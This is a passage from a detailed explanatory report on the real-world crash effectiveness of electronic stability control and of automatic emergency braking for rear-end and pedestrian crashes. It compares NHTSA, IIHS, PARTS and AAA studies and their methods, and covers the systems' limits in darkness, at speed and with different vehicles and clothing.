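The yearly figure has climbed as ESC has spread. It was 551 in 2008, according to U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) saved an estimated 1,144 lives* (2014). Adding up the yearly estimates, with the revised figures from 2011 on, gives about 8,900 lives from 2008 to 2015. (A total of 4,100 for 2010 to 2014, which IIHS attributed to NHTSA in 2016, does not fit: the agency's revised estimates for 2011 to 2014 alone add up to 5,076.)

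NHTSA considers its count conservative. The count leaves out vehicles on which ESC was optional, because the vehicle identification number does not show whether the buyer chose it. In 2015, 1,351 people died in relevant crashes in such vehicles. The count also leaves out all collisions between vehicles. On the other hand, the formula treats a percentage of crashes as if it were a percentage of deaths.

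Most of the benefit was still to come in 2015, because cars last a long time. Up to model year 2005, fewer than one in five vehicles sold in the United States had ESC. By 2014, three model years after ESC became compulsory, the vehicles built with it since model year 2006 numbered about 118 million, equal to 46.5 percent of registered vehicles. HLDI predicted that it would take until 2032 for 95 percent of registered vehicles to have ESC as standard or optional equipment.

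### Do drivers take more risks?

A driver who feels protected may go faster or pay less attention. Researchers call this risk compensation or behavioural adaptation. In a survey of 2,000 private drivers, half of whom had ESC, people reported driving more carelessly when they believed their car had it. Men and younger drivers were the most inclined to take risks. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn point out that some drivers changed their behaviour in response to an earlier technology, antilock brakes, which some researchers now think have no effect on safety.

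Drivers' survey answers may not match how they drive. If drivers with ESC took much bigger risks, they should have more crashes of the kinds ESC can't prevent, such as hitting pedestrians. NHTSA has watched for this since Dang found, from very little data, that cars with ESC had 36 percent more fatal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Sivinski later found a 9 percent increase for cars, and Kahane, who left out animals, found a 6 percent decrease. Both found an increase of about 11 percent for light trucks. None of these fatal-crash results was statistically significant.

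The effectiveness estimates already account for some risk compensation, because they come from real drivers on real roads and so reflect the effect of any extra skids caused by riskier driving. They would miss a change in habits that takes longer than the few years each study covers. A large change seems unlikely, though, because ESC intervenes so rarely and subtly that many drivers never notice it.

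### Are the estimates too high?

Sivinski checked his method by moving the comparison back two model years, so that neither group of vehicles had ESC. He should have found no effect, but for several light trucks he still found a significant reduction in crashes. Small year-to-year improvements in stability may have been responsible, in which case his main results credit some of their effect to ESC. He couldn't tell how much, so he didn't correct for it.

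Af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2023) challenge the published estimates more radically in *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates*. They used national trends from 1991 to 2021 to check whether fatal crashes had fallen as much as those estimates predicted. Rollovers and single-vehicle crashes were generally already declining before ESC arrived, and declined more slowly afterwards. The effect on rollovers was at most two-thirds of what earlier studies had claimed, and they detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes. They attribute the higher estimates to the crashes that earlier studies used as controls, and to safety-minded people choosing cars with ESC.

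Self-selection is a weaker objection to NHTSA's before-and-after comparisons than to some other studies. National trends also have a serious weakness, because other things that affect driving change at the same time. NHTSA's figures imply that about 9,800 people died in relevant single-vehicle crashes in 2015 and that about 11,700 would have died without ESC, a difference of 17 percent. That difference had built up over more than a decade, at one or two percent a year, so changes in how much, how fast or how attentively people drove could easily have hidden it.

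The rollover result is also hard to reconcile with the result for single-vehicle crashes. ESC prevents rollovers mainly by keeping vehicles on the road, so if it has reduced rollovers, it should also have prevented some collisions with trees and poles. Two-thirds of Kahane's rollover estimates would be about 40 percent for cars and 49 percent for light trucks. Webb's figure for cars and light trucks together, 47.7 percent, falls within that range.

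## How many rear-end crashes does automatic braking prevent?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the vehicle ahead. The best evidence comes from the quasi-induced exposure study that PARTS published in November 2025, which covered 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and crashes in 16 states. The results depend on the worst injury in the crash:

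| Worst injury | Striking crashes with AEB | Striking crashes without AEB | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 115,223 | 467,498 | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) |
| Moderate or worse | 8,375 | 37,663 | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) |
| Moderate only | 7,311 | 32,983 | 57.0% (55.4–58.5) |
| Fatal or serious | 1,064 | 4,680 | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |

These are the combined effects of AEB and forward collision warning (FCW).

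An earlier report on the same vehicles, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), includes the counts of control crashes, which show how much the statistical adjustments matter. Cars with AEB struck another vehicle 115,248 times and were struck 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. Cars without AEB struck another vehicle 467,649 times and were struck 618,350 times, a ratio of 0.76. On these counts alone, AEB would seem to prevent 58 percent of striking crashes. Adjusting for the driver, the road, the state and the age of the car lowers the estimate to 49 percent.

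Unmeasured differences between the two groups of drivers could account for all of the remaining 49 percent only if their effect were more than three times as large as the net effect of all the measured ones, on the logarithmic scale that the regression uses.

### Why injuries fall more and the gravest crashes fall less

AEB reduces moderate-or-worse injury crashes by more than it reduces crashes in general because a crash that still happens may happen at a lower speed. Of every 100 crashes that would have caused a moderate or worse injury without AEB, 49 never happen if AEB prevents these as often as any others. The measured reduction means that about 45 of the other 51 still cause an injury that bad, so in about 6 the car slowed enough to prevent one. Other splits between crashes prevented and crashes made less severe would fit the data equally well.

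AEB should also make fatal and serious crashes less severe, yet their number falls by only 42 percent. That figure includes crashes that still happened but did less harm, so AEB probably prevents fewer than 42 percent of fatal and serious crashes outright.

PARTS suggests that the most serious crashes more often involve high speeds, impaired drivers and other circumstances that AEB is not designed for. Speed is a plausible cause. In the earlier example with realistic brake delay, if the system commands braking one second before impact, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in time, but a car travelling at 100 km/h still hits the obstacle at about 70 km/h.

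Not every study finds this drop. Cicchino and Kidd compared crash rates per registered vehicle for models from 2016 to 2020 and found that front crash prevention reduced crashes into other passenger vehicles by 53 percent overall and by 51 percent when someone died or was seriously injured. The interval around the second figure, 43 to 59 percent, overlaps with the one from PARTS. The PARTS estimate is probably better because it is based on more than five times as many of these crashes and adjusts for the driver's age, alcohol and drugs, seat belt use and whether anyone over 65 was in the car, none of which Cicchino and Kidd could adjust for. Still, the true difference in effect between serious and ordinary crashes may be smaller than 7 percentage points.

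### Newer cars do better

The reduction in all striking crashes rose gradually, from 45.5 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023. (The executive summary of the PARTS report gives 44 and 53 percent.) Out of every 100 crashes that would have happened without AEB, about 54 still happened in the older cars and 48 in the newer ones.

The reduction rose from 49.1 to 58.5 percent for moderate-or-worse injury crashes and from 36.1 to 44.3 percent for fatal or serious ones. Neither increase was statistically significant according to the report's results section, but its discussion describes the first as significant. All these figures for recent cars also depend on PARTS's correction for model year.

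Better hardware and software are the obvious explanation for the trend, and track tests give it some support. In one test in NHTSA's consumer rating programme, a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) comes up behind a vehicle moving at 20 mph (32 km/h) and has to brake without help from the driver. PARTS found that AEB prevented fewer real crashes in models that failed this test than in cars with AEB generally. The same was true of models that failed a test in which the system has to add to the driver's braking. Models with no test results on file did better than average, but PARTS warns against reading much into that because some of them may have passed tests missing from its records.

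### How the estimate settled at about half

The first large studies covered systems that worked only in slow traffic. According to Cicchino, a 2015 international study led by Brian Fildes found 38 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes among Volvos and Mazdas with low-speed AEB in Europe and Australia. A 2016 Swedish study of Volvos found 27 percent fewer rear-end crashes of all kinds.

In January 2016, IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* reported that a warning alone reduced these crashes in the United States by 23 percent, and a warning with AEB by 39 percent. After the researchers added cars from Fiat Chrysler and another year of crashes from some states, the figures rose to 27 and 50 percent. The estimate for a warning with AEB was still unsettled, since a modest amount of extra data raised it by 11 points.

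Cicchino published the revised version in 2017. Later studies, with far more cars, ended up close to it:

| Study | Warning alone, all crashes | Warning alone, injury crashes | Warning with AEB, all crashes | Warning with AEB, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, 2017 | 27% | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| Cicchino, 2018 (General Motors) | 17% | 30% | 43% | 64% |
| First PARTS study, 2022 | 16% | 19% | 49% | 53% |
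| Cicchino and Kidd, 2023 (crashes into passenger vehicles) | – | – | 53% | 58% |
| PARTS, November 2025 | – | – | 49% | 55% |

The last injury figure leaves out "possible" injuries, which the others include. The General Motors figures are the least certain in the table because the cars with AEB had only 56 rear-end striking crashes with injuries.

*Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, describes the first PARTS study. It covered 47 million vehicles in 13 states, about half as many vehicles as the later study, and also found a 49 percent reduction. The second study added three newer model years, and newer cars do better, but other changes may have offset that gain. The second study also added many pickups, on which AEB works less well, included Ford and Hyundai, dropped Nissan, and introduced the correction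 for recent model years.

### Low-speed systems

Cicchino's 2017 study also covered an early version of Volvo's City Safety, which worked only up to 19 mph (31 km/h) and gave no warning before it braked. Volvos with this system ran into the vehicle ahead 43 percent less often than other luxury cars and SUVs of similar size, and their rate of rear-end crashes with injuries was 45 percent lower.

The reduction IIHS found was 39 percent on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, 54 percent at 40 to 45 mph, and 25 percent at 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. A system that switches off at 19 mph can still help on a 45 mph road because traffic there often moves much more slowly than the limit allows. Cicchino pointed out that such roads tend to have many traffic lights. Congestion has the same effect on faster roads.

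City Safety was standard equipment, so nobody in the study had chosen it as an extra. But the comparison cars came from other makes, and Volvo buyers may drive differently from buyers of other luxury cars.

Adaptive cruise control might also have prevented some of the crashes credited to AEB in the early figures, because nearly all the cars with AEB other than the Volvos had it. Most of the Volvos with City Safety did not have it, and they still had over 40 percent fewer striking crashes.

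### What braking adds to a warning

A warning works only if the driver reacts to it, and the table shows how many more crashes are prevented when the car can also brake by itself. In the first PARTS study, a warning alone prevented 16 of every 100 crashes, leaving 84. With AEB as well, 51 remained, so automatic braking prevented 33 of those 84, or 39 percent. The same calculation gives 32 percent for Cicchino's 2017 figures and 31 percent for the General Motors cars. These percentages are rough, because the cars with only a warning were often different models or had different sensors. The General Motors cars with only a warning used just a camera with a range of 60 metres, while those with AEB could detect a vehicle at about 110 metres.

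Early evidence conflicted on whether a warning alone reduces injuries. In the first version of the IIHS study, a warning alone reduced injury crashes by only 6 percent, which could have been due to chance. Cicchino found this surprising, according to IIHS, because HLDI had seen large reductions in injury claims for cars with the feature. Additional data raised the estimate to 20 percent, and Aukema and colleagues later found a 19 percent reduction, with an interval from 13 to 25 percent. Both results were more consistent with the insurance claims.

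The effect of warnings alone matters less every year for new cars. PARTS had stopped estimating it by its 2025 studies because so few newer models have a warning without AEB.

### Pickups and heavy vehicles

About one in five registered passenger vehicles in the United States is a pickup, and pickups tend to get safety equipment later than cars do. Cicchino (2023) found that AEB reduced pickups' rear-end striking crashes by 34 percent, and those with injuries by the same percentage. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious crashes was 76 percent, but there were too few such crashes to rule out chance.

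PARTS also found that AEB had a weaker effect in full-size pickups than in other vehicles. It could not show that AEB prevented any rear-end crashes in heavy-duty models, the largest pickups it studied.

Weight may be part of the reason. PARTS compared vehicles by their maximum loaded weight and found that AEB's effectiveness rose by about 4 percent for each 1,000-pound (454 kg) reduction in that weight. It excluded heavy-duty pickups from this calculation so that they could not produce the trend by themselves. PARTS suggests that extra weight may lengthen the braking distance and make the system less responsive.

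Physics gives only limited support to that idea, because weight hardly affects a vehicle's shortest possible stopping distance if its brakes are strong enough. Heavier vehicles also differ from lighter ones in other ways, such as their brakes, their sensors, who drives them and what they carry or tow. PARTS says it could not separate the effect of weight from that of vehicle type, so it is too early to conclude that making a car lighter would make its AEB work better.

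Large trucks are a different case again. Teoh (2021), in *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash*, rates, studied the heaviest class of American trucks on motorways and similar roads. He had video from inside the fleet's trucks and knew how far they had travelled, so he could calculate crashes per mile directly:

| System | Rear-end crashes | All police-reportable crashes |
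|---|---|---|
| Warning alone | 44% fewer | 22% fewer |
| AEB | 41% fewer | 12% fewer |

Adding automatic braking to a warning roughly doubles or triples the benefit in cars, but it had no measurable added benefit in these trucks. Professional drivers may respond better to warnings, or the companies that bought AEB may have run their trucks on different routes. It isn't possible to tell which from crash rates alone.

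The videos also show what the systems did in the rear-end crashes that still occurred. Trucks with only a warning system had sounded a warning in 31 percent of them. AEB had intervened in 43 percent, and in about two-thirds of those cases it had applied the brakes. When either system did intervene, the truck lost more than half its speed on average before the impact. So in most of the remaining crashes, the system had apparently not recognised the danger at all. (These percentages come only from crashes, so they say nothing about how often the systems miss a danger in general. Every time a system worked well enough, there was no crash to film.)

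### What the car runs into

AEB prevents fewer crashes when the vehicle ahead is not a car. Cicchino and Kidd compared more than 160,000 crashes by the type of vehicle that the car ran into:

| Vehicle ahead | All crashes | Injury crashes | Fatal or serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 53% (53–54) | 58% (56–59) | 51% (43–59) |
| Medium or heavy truck | 38% (34–43) | 44% (35–51) | 49% (28–64) |
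| Motorcycle | 41% (27–53) | 46% (30–58) | 62% (34–78) |

The differences in the first two columns are probably real. The estimates in the last column are too uncertain to show any difference, and the high figure for motorcycles comes from only 66 crashes, 14 of them involving cars with front crash prevention.

Police in Texas often code pickups as "trucks". Cicchino and Kidd checked the identification numbers of vehicles coded this way, where they could, and found that half were pickups. Had they not corrected for this, AEB would have appeared to work better against trucks than it does.

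PARTS, using a different method, also found that AEB was less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a truck other than a pickup.

One likely cause is that the systems detect trucks and motorcycles less reliably than cars. In track tests that Cicchino and Kidd cite, the warning systems of five recent models reacted less often to a tractor-trailer, medium trucks and a dummy motorcycle than to a dummy car. Most official test programmes began with a target that looks like the back of a car, which gave manufacturers good reason to concentrate on cars. Speed could be another cause, because heavy trucks do more of their driving on motorways, where AEB has less time to act. Cicchino and Kidd could not tell how much each cause contributes.

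Passenger vehicles hit trucks or motorcycles in about 3 percent of the rear-end crashes they cause, but in 43 percent of the fatal ones. Cicchino and Kidd estimate that if every passenger vehicle in the United States had AEB that worked as well against trucks and motorcycles as it does against cars, it would prevent over 5,500 more crashes into trucks and 500 more into motorcycles each year than current systems would.

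This difference explains only a little of AEB's weaker effect on fatal or serious crashes. In the same data, the vehicle ahead was a truck or motorcycle in 17 percent of the fatal or serious crashes caused by cars without front crash prevention. If the system prevented 53 percent of crashes into passenger vehicles, 38 percent into trucks and 41 percent into motorcycles, regardless of severity, it would prevent 51 percent of fatal or serious crashes. That is close to the 53 percent for all crashes and well above the 42 percent that PARTS measured. It would prevent 47 percent of fatal crashes, in which the vehicle ahead is much more often a truck or motorcycle.

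### Roads, weather and drivers

The first PARTS study gives the clearest figures for different conditions. Aukema and colleagues found these reductions for a warning with AEB:

| Condition | Reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 42% | 50% in daylight |
| Wet or otherwise not dry road | 44% | 49% on a dry road |
| Bad weather | 42% | 49% in good weather |
| Bend | 34% | 50% on a straight road |
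| At a junction | 45% | 49% overall |
| Speed limit under 25 mph (40 km/h) | 24% | 49% overall |
| Driver aged 75 or over | 34% | 49% overall |

The later PARTS studies found the same patterns. The weak result on bends is unsurprising, because the system has to predict where the driver will steer and its sensors may stop detecting the vehicle ahead as the road curves.

There are likelier explanations than poor braking for AEB's low figure on the slowest roads. Aukema and colleagues point out that some systems don't work below a minimum speed. Police in some states are also less likely to record minor crashes, so the slow crashes in the data may not be typical.

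Nobody has a good explanation for the difference by age. Older drivers may use the systems less, drive differently or have different kinds of crashes. In the General Motors study, drivers aged 70 or over rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, so the few such crashes they had may be unusual. PARTS also tested the factors in the table one at a time, so the apparent effect of each may partly reflect the effect of another. Bad weather and wet roads, for example, mostly occur together.

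### The crashes that remain

Another way to find the weak points of AEB is to look at the crashes that cars with it still have. If AEB prevents a smaller proportion of crashes in one situation than in others, that situation will make up a larger share of the crashes that remain. Suppose that 95 of 100 rear-end crashes happen on clear roads and 5 on ice, and that AEB prevents half of the crashes on clear roads but only a fifth of those on ice. That leaves 47.5 crashes on clear roads and 4 on ice. The share of crashes that happen on ice rises from 5 percent to about 8 percent, although their number has fallen.

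Cicchino and David Zuby used this approach for IIHS in 2019. According to Cicchino and Kidd's summary, the rear-end crashes of cars with front crash prevention were more likely to be on roads with a speed limit of 70 mph (113 km/h) or more, on snow or ice, or when one of the vehicles was turning. The odds that the vehicle ahead was not an ordinary passenger vehicle, but most often a truck or a motorcycle, were 61 percent higher.

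That last figure gives a rough estimate of effectiveness. If AEB failed to prevent 50 of every 100 crashes into cars, it would have failed to prevent about 1.61 times as many, or 80 of every 100, into these other vehicles, preventing only a fifth of them. Cicchino and Kidd's later estimates of 38 and 41 percent are much higher. Part of the difference may be real progress, but the earlier study also counted special-purpose vehicles, and the calculation assumes that cars with and without AEB met trucks and motorcycles equally often.

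### What this means for crashes as a whole

Cicchino estimated that FCW and AEB on every vehicle could have prevented almost one million crashes and more than 400,000 injuries in 2014.

The actual numbers are still well below that because most cars on the road are too old to have the system. HLDI estimated that 28 percent of registered passenger vehicles had front crash prevention in 2022, according to Cicchino and Kidd. If all of them had systems that prevented 49 percent of striking crashes, and cars with and without the systems were otherwise alike, rear-end crashes would have fallen by about 14 percent. American police recorded almost 2.4 million rear-end crashes in 2016, so that would be about 330,000 a year. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since some of those systems only warned the driver.

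The effect on deaths and serious injuries is smaller, because most rear-end crashes are minor. In the PARTS data, about 1 percent of rear-end striking crashes were fatal or serious, compared with 2.1 percent of all crashes. If rear-end crashes make up a third of all crashes, they account for roughly a sixth of fatal or serious crashes. If every vehicle had AEB and it prevented 42 percent of those rear-end crashes, the total number of fatal and serious crashes would fall by only about 7 percent.

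Single-vehicle road departures, the crashes that stability control does most to prevent, are much more dangerous than rear-end crashes. The PARTS study includes about 583,000 rear-end striking crashes and 193,000 road departures, but fewer than 6,000 of the rear-end crashes were fatal or serious, compared with more than 7,500 of the road departures.

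## Does automatic braking protect pedestrians?

Automatic braking prevents some crashes with pedestrians, but the two main American studies give different estimates of how many. IIHS estimated that pedestrian AEB, which detects and brakes for people on foot as well as vehicles, reduces crashes that injure a pedestrian by about 30 percent. PARTS estimated a reduction of 8.5 percent in a similar group of crashes. Both estimates are well below the reduction in rear-end crashes from AEB, which is about 50 percent. There is also evidence that the benefit disappears on unlit roads at night, where over a third of pedestrian deaths occur.

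### Two very different estimates

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars of the same model and year with and without pedestrian AEB, using models on which it was optional. Cars with it hit pedestrians 27 percent less often per insured vehicle year. A second analysis, using quasi-induced exposure, gave a 25 percent reduction. PARTS compared all the cars in its data that had pedestrian AEB with all those that didn't, regardless of model, and left out crashes in which nobody was hurt.

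| | Cicchino, 2022 | PARTS, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 1,381 | 17,220 |
| Model years | 2017–2020 | 2015–2023 |
| Place and time | 18 states, 2017–2020 | 16 states, 2016–2023 |
| People hit | Pedestrians | Pedestrians, cyclists, people on scooters or in wheelchairs |
| Impacts counted | All, unless the car was reversing | Frontal, with only one vehicle involved |
| Measure of exposure | Insured vehicle years; in the second analysis, being struck from behind | Being struck from behind |
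| Reduction in injury crashes | 30% (17 to 40); second analysis 29% (9 to 45) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
| Reduction in fatal or serious crashes | 21% (−9 to 43); second analysis 3% (−56 to 40) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

The PARTS result for fatal or serious crashes is statistically significant but too imprecise to show whether the system is more or less effective against them than against milder crashes.

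### Why the estimates differ

Chance may account for part of the gap. Both studies used quasi-induced exposure, and their intervals for injury crashes overlap, so a true effect of 10 to 13 percent would be consistent with both. That range is below the interval from Cicchino's other analysis, which starts at 17 percent.

The control crashes probably don't explain the difference between the two studies, because both used the same kind and Cicchino got almost the same result without using control crashes. They could still distort the estimate of a small effect. If cars with pedestrian AEB are struck from behind 6 percent less often, as cars with AEB were in PARTS's mileage study, then the measured reduction of 8.5 percent corresponds to a real reduction of 14 percent (1 − 0.915 × 0.94).

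Including cyclists could lower the PARTS figure if the systems detect them less well, but probably not all the way to 8.5 percent. Even if pedestrian AEB prevented 29 percent of crashes with pedestrians and none with anyone else, the average would fall that far only if 71 percent of the people hit were not pedestrians, and American drivers injure more pedestrians than cyclists. The restriction to frontal impacts makes the gap harder to explain, because a forward-looking system should be best at preventing those crashes.

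The mix of cars is a more likely explanation. Honda and Subaru made 83 percent of the cars with pedestrian AEB that hit someone in Cicchino's study. An HLDI study found 35 percent fewer pedestrian-related injury claims for Subarus with the system, according to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022). Studies of General Motors and Toyota cars found reductions of 14 and 16 percent, neither statistically significant. The PARTS data cover all four companies and five others.

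Statistical adjustment probably matters at least as much. In August 2026 PARTS published counts for 7,447 crashes with people outside vehicles. About 25 percent of the cars that hit someone had pedestrian AEB, compared with 32 percent of the cars in control crashes. Those counts alone would suggest that the system prevents 29 percent of such crashes, close to the IIHS study's estimate. Adjusting for the driver, the road and the age of the car apparently removes most of that effect. The adjustment for rear-end crashes was almost as large, but the unadjusted effect was much bigger.

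Cicchino had less need to adjust for the car, but her study has a different weakness. Over 70 percent of the crashed cars with pedestrian AEB also had automatic high beams, and most of the others did not. The high beams may have prevented some crashes at night, though they can't have caused the 32 percent reduction she found in daylight.

Her comparison is cleaner, but the PARTS sample is larger and more varied. The average effect across all makes is probably between the two estimates, though the effect may differ a lot from one company's system to another.

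### Where the benefit disappears

For 646 of the crashes, Cicchino knew the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning:

| Condition | Pedestrian crashes with the system | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% fewer | 49% to 9% fewer |
| Dawn, dusk or lit road at night | 33% fewer | 56% fewer to 1% more |
| Unlit road at night | 32% more | 25% fewer to 133% more |
| Speed limit 25 mph (40 km/h) or less | 32% fewer | 55% fewer to 2% more |
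| 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% fewer | 54% to 5% fewer |
| 40–45 mph (64–72 km/h) | 22% fewer | 45% fewer to 19% more |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | 32% more | 30% fewer to 150% more |
| Car not turning | 34% fewer | 49% to 13% fewer |
| Car turning | 10% more | 29% fewer to 68% more |

None of the three increases is statistically significant, so they show no measurable benefit from AEB but don't show that it does harm. When Cicchino left out crashes on unlit roads at night, crashes on fast roads and crashes involving turning cars, the reduction rose to 45–49 percent, close to AEB's effect on rear-end crashes.

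The crash evidence on darkness is limited. Only about 70 of the 646 crashes happened on unlit roads at night, although the difference from daylight was statistically significant. PARTS found no significant variation with light, and its unadjusted counts imply reductions of 25 percent in daylight, 33 percent on lit roads at night and 29 percent on unlit roads at night. PARTS would have needed about 50 percent more crashes for a difference of the size it observed to be significant.

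If automatic braking does fail on unlit or high-speed roads, it fails where pedestrian crashes are more likely to be fatal. Unlit roads at night had 14 percent of American pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36 percent of the fatal ones, according to IIHS and HLDI. Roads with speed limits of 40 mph or more had about a third of pedestrian crashes in 2019 and over 60 percent of the deaths. Turning vehicles are involved in over a third of pedestrian crashes but few of the fatal ones.

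In 2019, 48 percent of the pedestrian deaths happened on unlit roads at night or on roads with speed limits of at least 50 mph. If pedestrian AEB prevented none of those deaths and a third of the rest, it would prevent 17 percent of the total. Haus and colleagues, whom Cicchino cites, estimated that an optimally designed system could reduce the risk of death by 84 to 87 percent.

Slowing down before impact also protects a pedestrian less than it protects someone inside a car. By one estimate that Cicchino cites, a pedestrian's average risk of a very severe injury is 90 percent at an impact speed of 48 mph (77 km/h), 75 percent at 41 mph (66 km/h) and 50 percent at 33 mph (53 km/h). Braking from 77 to 66 km/h removes about a quarter of the car's kinetic energy but lowers that risk only from 90 to 75 percent.

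### Why darkness and speed are a problem

Pedestrian AEB usually relies on a camera to recognise a person, which requires contrast between the person and the background. On an unlit road, the headlights must provide enough light for this. With the brake delay used earlier and 0.2 seconds for detection, a car at 40 km/h can stop in time if it begins to detect the pedestrian about 12 metres away. At 80 km/h, it needs 37 metres. Light from a lamp weakens with the square of distance, so a pedestrian at 37 metres receives about a tenth as much light as one at 12 metres. Low beams also point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, which leaves the pedestrian's upper body darker.

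IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes tests of eight small SUVs on a dark track. Performance typically dropped from the top rating, "superior", to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, did as well in darkness as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight.

The two best performers at night, the Toyota C-HR and Ford Bronco Sport, combined a camera with radar. But three other SUVs with both sensors did no better than the two that had only cameras. More light helps, but how the system uses its sensors can matter more. Good headlights didn't guarantee a good result, and on low beams the C-HR beat all the others even when fitted with headlights that IIHS rated poor.

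### People who appear late or from the side

Even in daylight, a person who steps out from behind a parked car may leave too little time for an approaching car to stop. Suppose the person walks at 5 km/h and is one metre from the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The person reaches that path in 0.72 seconds, in which the car covers 10 metres. Detecting the person and applying the brakes would take up part of that time, so the car would still be travelling at about 39 km/h when it reached the person.

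In the PARTS data from 2026, 29 percent of the cars that hit someone aged 15 to 19 had pedestrian AEB, compared with 24 percent of those that hit someone aged 20 to 64. PARTS suggests that teenagers may take more risks and give the sensors less time, which might explain this odd result, but it has no data on how the teenagers behaved.

Someone approaching from the side may also be outside the sensor's field of view. If a car and a person are on course to collide at right angles, both at constant speed, the angle θ between the car's direction and the person stays the same until they meet:

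tan θ = person's speed / car's speed

When a car is travelling at 50 km/h, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h on a collision course is 6 degrees to the side, and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h is 17 degrees to the side. At 20 km/h, the angles are 14 and 37 degrees. A camera that covers 25 degrees on each side would see the pedestrian at both speeds, but at the lower speed it would miss the cyclist until just before impact. Detecting cyclists therefore requires a wider view than detecting pedestrians, especially in slow city traffic. Neither crash study gives a separate figure for cyclists.

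Turning cars also need a wide view. When a car follows a circular path, the angle between its current direction and a point ahead on the path is half the angle it must turn to reach that point. If a driver is about to turn 80 degrees into a side street, someone on the crossing there is 40 degrees to the side. Cicchino gives another reason for the poor results in turns. When a driver is steering, the system has difficulty judging whether the driver can still avoid the crash. Designers may choose not to have the system brake in that case, to prevent false activations.

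### Reflective clothing

Clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see can make them harder for a car to detect. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. They varied its clothing and the street lighting, from none to 20 lux, the level that American federal guidance recommends for crossings. These are the average speed reductions before impact, with low beams except where stated:

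| Clothing and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, all lighting levels | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips on limbs and joints, all lighting levels | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |

Over the experiment, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs, the Mazda in 88 percent and the Subaru in 2 percent. Street lighting at 20 lux raised the Mazda's speed reduction to 84 percent when the dummy wore black, but made little difference when it wore white.

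Strips on the limbs and joints help human drivers because people readily recognise the pattern of a moving body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the Honda and Mazda systems may have detected separate pieces instead of a whole person. They also warn that official tests, which use dummies with a standard appearance, may encourage carmakers to design systems that recognise little else. Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is, but the Subaru shows that a system can avoid it.

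Road workers wear reflective strips on fluorescent fabric, which might preserve the outline of the body better than strips on black. The American motoring association AAA tested clothing of that kind on four cars, again at 40 km/h with low beams and no street lighting. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives these counts of runs in which the car avoided the dummy:

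| Car | 2019 tests, ordinary clothing | 2025 tests, ordinary clothing | 2025 tests, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The Accord neither warned nor braked in any night run with high-visibility clothing, though it stopped every time in daylight. The other three vehicles did at least as well with that clothing as without it.

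### Are newer systems better at night?

The AAA results show a clear improvement, from no successes in 16 runs in 2019 to 12 in 20 in 2025 with the dummy in ordinary clothing. The tests cover one fairly low speed, so they are weak evidence of how the systems perform on the faster roads where most pedestrians die. The Tesla also failed in daylight, twice hitting the ordinarily dressed dummy at about 26 km/h without applying its automatic brakes.

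IIHS introduced a night-time rating in August 2022, after its crash study. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top score, although 19 had one of the top two ratings in daylight, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Few Vehicles Excel in New Nighttime Pedestrian Autobrake Test* (2022). Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy at every speed in both scenarios, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Evaluation* (2022).

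Ratings seem to influence carmakers. When IIHS made its daylight pedestrian test a condition of its safety awards, one in five of the vehicles it tested earned the top score, and two years later nearly half did. For 2026, IIHS requires a "good" result in its pedestrian test for its highest award and at least "acceptable" for the lower one. By late March, 63 vehicles had won one of these awards, according to IIHS's *News releases*. It is harder to tell how much of the progress at night is due to the ratings, because NHTSA was also preparing to require pedestrian braking in the dark.

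Crash records can't yet confirm the improvement. PARTS estimated a larger benefit for model years 2020 to 2023 than for earlier ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The newest cars in its data are also three years older than those now on sale.

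## How well must automatic braking perform, and how often does it brake wrongly?

Carmakers, insurers and regulators have set very different standards for automatic emergency braking (AEB). The mildest lets a car hit a stopped car as long as it slows a little first. The strictest, an American standard due to apply from 2029, allows no contact at test speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Carmakers say meeting it will make cars brake more often when there is no danger. NHTSA, which wrote the standard, knows of no data that could show whether they are right.

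| American requirement or rating | Highest test speed | What the car has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' pledge, 2016 | 25 mph (40 km/h) | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, or by 5 mph in both |
| IIHS rating, 2024 | 43 mph (70 km/h) | Warn early and stop, or slow substantially |
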